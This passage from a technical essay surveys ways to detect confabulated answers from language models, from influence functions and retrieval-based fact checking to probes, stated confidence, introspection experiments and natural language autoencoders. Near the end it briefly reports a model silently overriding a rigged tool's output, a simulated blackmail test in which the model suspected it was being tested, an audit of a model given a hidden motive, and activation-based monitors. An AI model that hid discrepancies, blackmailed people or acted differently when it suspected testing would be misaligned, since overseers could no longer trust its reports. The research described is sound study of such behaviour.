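Here $z$ is a training text, $z'$ is the claim, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model assigns a text a low probability. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ shows how small changes to the weights $\theta$ would affect that loss, and the matrix $H$ corrects for the curvature of the loss. If we ignore the correction, the score is high when the two gradients point the same way. With only two weights, a claim with the gradient (2, 1) would score 3 with a text whose gradient is (1, 1), and 0 with a text whose gradient is (−1, 2). A high score means that training on the text should have made the claim more probable.

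Real models have billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate $H$, and they disagree about how well the approximations work. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search beats gradient-based methods in some tests and loses to them in others. *DATE-LM* (2025) attributes keyword search's successes to words shared by the source and the question. After altering the data to remove this advantage, it found that methods for estimating influence did better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

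Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions by retraining small models. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they trained one model on data that included the sentences containing it, and a second on the same data without those sentences. After checking that only the first model had learned the fact, they tested whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. On average, the texts with high scores were relevant, but they didn't always contain the fact.

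Using influence to detect confabulations has two further problems. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that estimates for single texts can miss the combined effect of a group, which matters for a fact that many texts state, such as Obama's birthplace. The method also ranks texts for any claim, including an invented one. For "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland", the top result might be a biography of someone else, and a person or another program would have to check it to find that it doesn't support the claim.

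A claim is grounded in the training data only if a training text both supports it and caused the model's answer. Word matching can find a text that supports the claim, but it doesn't show that the text caused the answer. Influence methods can find a text that caused the answer but doesn't support the claim. Tests of both methods mostly use facts that models have learned, so they show little about how the methods handle made-up claims.

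Access to the training corpus could still help identify lucky guesses, which comparing answers with the facts would not expose. Sindlinger and colleagues mention research in which models answered correctly even though no matching training text mentioned both parts of the fact. The researchers attributed this to the models' preference for certain answers and to what they had learned from related facts. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

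### Checking claims by search

When the ground is the fact itself, evidence from the web or an encyclopedia usually stands in for it. Systems such as FActScore and SAFE break an answer into atomic claims, each stating one fact, retrieve evidence for each claim, and have a language model judge whether the evidence supports it.

Checking a claim can fail at the first step, because the claim may lose its meaning outside the original answer. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) kept "Moby was born Richard Melville Hall" but discarded "He rose to international fame" because a reader couldn't tell who "he" was. They removed 21% of their collected claims, mostly for similar reasons.

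The search can also miss the evidence. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe two such cases in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*. In the first, a model correctly named Taylor Momsen as the actress who played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film about the Grinch, but the search returned nothing about her and the checker marked the answer as a hallucination. In the second, an answer named the wrong composers for the theme from the television series *S.W.A.T.*, and the checker accepted it after the search found nothing relevant. The checker judged both answers correctly when it had the right passages.

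*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy depends on finding the evidence. A 9-billion-parameter model checked 293 claims, first against small collections of evidence that annotators had selected, then against full collections, including a complete copy of Wikipedia. The table shows its accuracy with one search per claim.

| Claims | Selected evidence | Full collection |
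|---|---|---|
| FEVER (based on Wikipedia) | 81% | 62% |
| FEVER 2.0 (written to be difficult) | 74% | 57% |
| AVeriTeC (real claims from public life) | 65% | 36% |

The fall on AVeriTeC has two possible causes, because the evidence also changed from annotators' summaries to archived web pages. On the two Wikipedia sets, almost all the loss came from 65 claims that the annotators labelled "not enough information". The checker gave that verdict for 49 of them with the small stores but for only 14 with all of Wikipedia. The small stores contained nothing on the subject of most of these claims. With the full collection, the checker found related pages and usually gave a firm verdict. Some of those verdicts may rest on evidence that the annotators missed, but others look like confabulations by the checker.

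Finding the evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. With the small stores, the checker was wrong about 62 of the claims for which evidence existed, and it had all the evidence for 56 of them. One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model concluded from a contradicting sentence that the claim was false, but then gave the verdict "supported". A program that checks verdicts for consistency detected the conflict and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

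Further searching did not reliably help. A version that chose its own searches made 8 to 11 calls to the model for each claim in the full collections, while the simple version made about one. Its accuracy was higher on two of the three sets and lower on the third, but none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance.

Search has a clear advantage when the world has changed since a model was trained. On 22 November, a search could have found the announcement that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had passed its checks, but no reading of an older model's activations could have revealed this. However, the checker receives the announcement as text in a prompt, just as it would receive an out-of-date page or an article repeating the 10% myth. A checker that treats whatever it retrieves as true has the same weakness as a detector of faithfulness.

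A search also can't show whether the model had any basis for its answer. If the model guesses a birthday correctly and an encyclopedia confirms it, the reader can rely on that date but gets no warning that the model's next guess is likely to be wrong.

### Internal and external detectors on the same questions

Su and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same answers, which Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B gave to 500 questions from each of six sets. Thirteen internal methods used probabilities, repeated samples or activations, and four external ones used keyword search over Wikipedia. Another model labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers and evidence that the detectors did not see. Human checkers agreed with at least 97% of its labels.

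Neither approach won consistently. The best internal method beat the best external one on four of the six sets for Llama and on three for Qwen. These counts favour the internal side, which had more methods to choose from, so it is fairer to follow particular methods across all six sets. Their average AUROCs were:

| Method | What it uses | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answer, adjusted for length | Internal | 0.72 | 0.66 |
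| Small classifier that reads retrieved passages | External | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Average of these two scores | Both | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Language model that judges retrieved passages | External | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Language model judge with an internal fallback | Both | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Averaging an internal score with an external one scored about 0.04 to 0.05 higher than either alone. The fallback version uses the judge's verdict if the evidence supports or contradicts the answer, and otherwise uses an internal measure such as entropy. Some combination of internal and external scores was best in ten of the twelve tests, though the best combination varied.

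Combining internal and external methods helps because they make different mistakes. When a method of one type misjudged an answer, a method of the other type was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for another method of the same type. External methods failed when the search missed the evidence. Internal methods could raise false alarms when a model knew the answer but could have worded it in many ways. For example, one model correctly answered that Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation and added some band history, but its uncertainty about the wording made the answer look invented.

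Some of these gains might shrink with better components. Azaria and Mitchell's type of classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.74 here, far below the best probes trained and tested on similar answers. The fallback also works only if the judge detects that it lacks evidence, and Pavlíček and colleagues' checker rarely did so when it found related pages.

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured efficiency as well as accuracy. Their internal method, INTRA, fits a probe to each middle layer and combines the scores. They trained it on claims from PopQA and tested it on nine sets of claims. For the main comparison, they gave the same model five Google search results and asked it whether each claim was true. They also asked without search results, using both the small models and the much larger GPT-4.1. The table gives AUROCs for five of the nine sets and the average for all nine. Every column except the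 last is for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Claims | INTRA | Asked without search | Asked with search | GPT-4.1 without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Claims from long answers on obscure subjects | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Statements about companies | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| X-Fact (25 languages) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
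| Average of all nine sets | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

INTRA matched the search method on average, but only because of PopQA, the source of its training examples. Without PopQA, the search method led 0.78 to 0.76. The search method also led by 0.05 to 0.07 on the other two small models, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini. INTRA is much faster, taking 56 milliseconds per claim on Ministral, compared with 950 for the search method.

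Comparing the same model with and without search isolates what the outside information adds. For Llama, search improved the score only on AVeriTeC and X-Fact, and it made no difference or slightly lowered the score on the other seven sets. AVeriTeC and X-Fact consist of claims that people had already fact-checked, so a web search may have found the published verdict. Some of the gain on X-Fact may also have occurred because, without search results, the models often declined to assess claims in languages other than English.

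GPT-4.1 without search beat the small model with search on every set except X-Fact. A larger model's stored knowledge can therefore largely substitute for search, at least for facts available when the model was trained. Eight of the nine sets date from 2024 or earlier, so their labels can't reflect recent events, where search should help most.

The two comparisons show that a source often adds information that a small model's activations lack, and that activations remain useful when the search fails. But both scored detectors on correctness and didn't label lucky guesses separately, so they don't show which approach is better at recognising grounded claims.

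### Deciding when to search

Because searching takes longer than reading activations, some systems use internal signals to choose which claims to look up. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a system that answers directly if the model is certain and its reasoning is consistent, and otherwise examines the claim further, for example by retrieving evidence. *EAVer* (2026) groups claims by subject, searches only if the model has medium or low confidence in at least one claim in the group, and runs at most eight searches per answer.

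This saves searches on claims the model has learned well, but it also skips confident errors, which most need an outside check. If a model is sure that Obama was born in Chicago, neither system will look it up. Cheang and colleagues warn that such associated hallucinations matter most for well-known subjects, where undetected errors damage users' trust more.

Outdated answers create the same problem, because a model can have high confidence in a fact that has since changed. A system would catch more of these answers if it also searched when a probe like Elbadry and colleagues' indicated a high risk of change, but it would still miss errors about stable facts, such as the Chicago error.

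## Whether the model itself can report the difference

A system that searches only when a model is unsure needs a way to detect that uncertainty. The simplest way would be to ask the model whether it recalled an answer or made it up.

A model's guesses may differ internally from its recalled answers even if it can't report that it is guessing. Such a difference can exist without anyone having found it, and a researcher with a probe may find one that has no effect on what the model writes. Disjunctivists hold a similar view about people, that seeing and hallucinating differ in kind even when the person can't tell which is happening. A model can also use a difference without describing it. When Claude declines a question about the unfamiliar Michael Batkin, its features for familiar names have affected the answer, but the refusal doesn't describe those features.

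### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Early probing studies found that probes were slightly more accurate than models' own answers, and some researchers compared the gap to lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this gap in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probabilities each model gave to possible answers with the output of a linear probe on its final layer. In their illustration, a model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, while the probe gives that answer a 0.1 chance of being correct.

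The probe was more accurate than the model's answers in all six combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.7 and 20.6 percentage points. But cases like the one about Sting, in which the model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, were common on only one of the three datasets, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset. Most disagreements arose when either the model or the probe had low confidence, and much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. A suitably weighted average of the two beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe 88.6% and the average 90.5%, so the answers contained some information the probe missed.

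The probe had also learned from labelled examples, while the models had not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, the model's own answers beat the probe on two of the three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 points. Some of what looked like hidden knowledge therefore came from the extra training.

Gekhman and colleagues, in *Inside-Out*, measured hidden knowledge more directly. For a question $q$ with a set $R$ of right answers and a set $W$ of wrong ones, they defined a model's knowledge as the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score $s$:

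$$K(q) = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in R} \sum_{b \in W} \mathbf{1}\big[s(q,a) > s(q,b)\big].$$

Knowledge of a question is measured as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher, which is an AUROC computed within that question. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations, and knowledge is hidden if the probe ranks the answers better. If a question has two right answers and five wrong ones, there are ten pairs. If the output probabilities rank five of them correctly and the probe ranks seven, the probe shows 40% more knowledge, which was the average gap across the three models tested. In extreme cases, the probe ranked a right answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

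Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tracked the right answer through the models' layers. They asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 PopQA questions each, and selected the questions on which the model ranked a wrong word above the first token of the right answer. They then tried to decode that token from the model's middle layers. They counted it as readable if it scored higher there than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question, such as other birthplaces.

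The right token was readable in 23% to 43% of the failures, depending on the model and the decoding method. A probe trained on random labels found it in 10% to 15%. The three decoding methods often gave different results on the same question, and all three could read the right token in only 10% to 16% of the failures. Ruscio and Thompson therefore warn against treating a readable token as something the model believes.

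To explain why a readable answer loses, they compare the final scores of the right token $a$ and its strongest rival $b$. Each score $z$ has a baseline part $\beta$, which is what the token gets on average across all the prompts, and a part $c$ that is specific to the question:

$$z_a - z_b = (\beta_a - \beta_b) + (c_a - c_b).$$

Suppose "Honolulu" has a baseline of 4 and gains 6 from the question, while "Chicago" has a baseline of 7 and gains 5. The question favours Honolulu by 1, but the baseline favours Chicago by 3, so the model outputs "Chicago". In the real data, the baseline favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures, and common tokens tended to have higher baselines. But removing the part of the final activation associated with word frequency produced the right token in only 2% to 5% of failures, so cancelling the advantage of common words rarely corrects the answer.

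Raising the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers worked far more often. It produced the right first token in 83% to 92% of failures, although the full answer was then right in only 31% to 38%. The method can't be used to correct errors, since the researcher has to know the answer to choose the token. The result is also weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the method worked no better when the token had been readable.

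Comparing a model's answers to the same question under different prompt formats is more convincing. For some questions, a model answered correctly with one format and incorrectly with another. Ruscio and Thompson copied activations from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers. This restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the activations came from a different question. Each model had only 18 to 45 such pairs of runs, but in these cases it had clearly learned something about the fact, even though one of its answers was wrong.

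Users can't easily benefit from this kind of hidden knowledge, because the test for readability starts from the right answer and checks whether the model's activations contain it. If the model says Obama was born in Chicago, a user would already need to know that he was born in Honolulu to look for a trace of that city in the activations.

### Confidence in words

Measures such as P(True) estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, but chatbot users usually see only words, such as "I'm 90% sure". The model generates these words the same way it generates any other text, so they presumably reflect how people express confidence as well as any uncertainty inside the model.

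*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) compared models' stated confidence with the consistency of their answers on SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. The researchers first asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Answers given with more confidence were more often right, but the percentages were consistently too high. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer came up. For o1-preview, the best calibrated model by this measure, that frequency roughly matched its accuracy, so repeated sampling revealed uncertainty that the stated percentages understated.

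Those models are two years old, and newer ones may do better. But Şenol and colleagues found that recent models differ widely in restraint and calibration, so a user can't assume that a particular model's expressions of confidence are reliable.

A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell its guesses from its recalled answers. Suppose a model gets 60% of football questions right and reports 60% confidence in every football answer. It is perfectly calibrated on football, but it reports the same confidence whether it recalled the answer or guessed. It could arrive at 60% just by recognising that the question is about football, as could a user who knew its record.

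### Asking a model whether it meant what it wrote

Researchers can test whether a report depends on a model's internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). In one experiment, Lindsey asked a Claude model for the first word that came to mind after an ordinary sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly, but filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word, "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident.

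That reply alone is weak evidence, because anyone reading the conversation could see that "bread" didn't fit. Lindsey then repeated the experiment, but added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations before the point where the word appeared. The model now tended to accept the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. The text was the same both times, so the altered activations must have caused the different replies. The model apparently judged whether it had meant the word partly by checking it against its earlier internal state.

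In a related experiment, Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even when Lindsey added the pattern at the most effective layer and strength. Lindsey describes the ability as unreliable and dependent on context.

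Even a reliable self-report of this kind would not detect confabulations, because it would show whether a word came from the model's own processing, and "Portland" does. If someone asked the model whether it had meant to write that Brenda Johnston was born there, "yes" would be correct. The experiment with altered activations also shows that a self-report can be no more accurate about the past than the activations it is based on. The model was wrong about where "bread" came from because the experimenters had altered its earlier activations to look as if it had produced the word.

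People face a similar problem when they decide whether they saw something or imagined it. Psychologists call this reality monitoring. In the standard account, which Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out in 1981, people rely on features of the experience, such as how detailed it is. Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues have since studied the judgement as it happens, by having people imagine a pattern while looking for a faint one on a screen. Their results suggest that the brain combines imagined and seen signals and treats the combined signal as real if it is strong enough. In a 2025 brain-imaging study, activity in the fusiform gyrus, part of the visual system, predicted whether people would judge a pattern to be real, including when they had only imagined it. A strength threshold works well if imagination is usually weaker than sight, but it fails when someone imagines something vividly. A model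 that judged its answers by the strength of its associations would fail in the same way on Obama and Chicago.

### Objections to calling this introspection

Some philosophers define introspection broadly enough to include such abilities. On the lightweight account, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that this definition leaves out what makes introspection distinctive.

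Zakharova first objects that introspection takes time and so needs a subject that persists throughout. In a person, memories, beliefs and intentions connect one moment with the next. A chatbot's only continuity, on this view, is a written record of the conversation, which the software adds to the prompt at every turn. A fictional character's diary can also read like the product of introspection, even though the character doesn't exist.

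Some philosophers might reply that a subject could exist for only a moment and still introspect, so Zakharova adds an objection, drawn from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, that doesn't depend on persistence. Someone who feels hungry may be wrong that the feeling is hunger, but can't sensibly wonder whether someone else is feeling it. Zakharova contrasts this with an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan, in which a model wrote a short text and then estimated its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The model judged from the style of its text and could have judged another model's text the same way, so it could be wrong about whose temperature it was estimating. A person could likewise infer from a muddled paragraph that its author had been anxious, whether or not they had written it themselves.

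The last objection is that monitoring one's own states is too common to count as introspection. A smart heating system, for example, tracks the temperature of each room, adjusts itself and sends reports to its owner's phone. Defenders of the lightweight account can reply that temperatures aren't mental states. Zakharova answers that the monitoring process could be the same whether or not the states it tracks are mental, so the account doesn't identify anything special about introspection as a process.

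The objection about public text seems right about the temperature experiment. The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its activations, so the model can find signs of it only in the words already chosen. The objection is weaker against Lindsey's experiment, where the text stayed the same and the reply changed. But the altered activations also led the model to accept someone else's word as its own. Gareth Evans, whom Zakharova discusses, would call a memory from someone else's past a "quasi-memory" and not remembering. A defender of model introspection could likewise treat the altered run as a case where the normal connection had been broken.

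A monitor that tracked whether an answer drew on stored knowledge would help catch confabulations even if it did not count as introspection. The objection about public text still matters in practice, because if a model assesses its answer only by rereading it, another model could assess it equally well. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than that of other models, which would show whether they use anything beyond the text.

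### Putting activations into words

Researchers can train a second system to describe a model's internal state instead of relying on the model to describe it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built such a system at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation $h$ and describes it in ordinary English. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation. The researchers train both copies to make $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$.

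They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect recovery scores 1. If guessing the average gave a mean squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor gave 0.15, the score would be 0.70. The systems in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

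The descriptions can reveal what the model doesn't write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and had it use a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool replied, and a separate method that traces which features influence an output supported this. When the model wrote its answer, the descriptions also referred to deception and to something being incorrect. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. The answer was true, but a user would have assumed it was grounded in the tool's output, and the descriptions gave a clue that it wasn't.

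Editing a description can also change what the model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model was likely to end the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. The model then switched to rhymes such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is evidence that at least some of the description reflected information the model was using.

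Other parts of the same descriptions were invented. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions' claims against the text Opus 4.6 was processing. The text supported about 64% of claims about its general theme, compared with 28% of those naming a person or thing and 24% of those giving a specific detail. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers give them more weight.

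The training method helps explain these errors, because it rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not the description is true. Even the name of the wrong Korean chronicle helps the reconstructor identify the subject as Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims and found that, on average, losing a true claim harmed the reconstruction most, followed by a false claim related to the subject, then an unrelated false claim. The differences were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it has more capacity than a simple linear probe to add plausible details that the activation doesn't contain.

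Researchers can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but they have no similar record of the model's thinking, so they can't directly check a description such as "the model suspects a test". The descriptions can also leave thoughts out. In one simulated scenario, designed to see whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but even the descriptions of tokens next to those remarks didn't mention the suspicion.

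Suppose the verbalizer described the activations behind "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland" as showing an unfamiliar name and a guess. That description would itself be a claim by a language model, so we would again have to ask whether it was grounded in the activations or merely plausible. A probe for familiar names could help check it, but researchers would need labelled examples to train the probe.

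The descriptions can be useful even if individual ones are unreliable. Anthropic tested them on a version of Claude that researchers had given a hidden motive. Automated investigators without access to its training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had the descriptions, and in under 3% when they didn't. The investigators could question the model further, so a misleading description slowed them down but didn't determine their conclusion.

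Demand for such tools is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey judged in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

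Lindsey is concerned with misbehaviour, and the tools may be less suited to checking facts. A description might capture that a name is unfamiliar, because this is a fairly general feature of an activation. Whether the model has associated Obama with Chicago as his birthplace or as a place where he worked is a specific detail, and the descriptions most often get details wrong.
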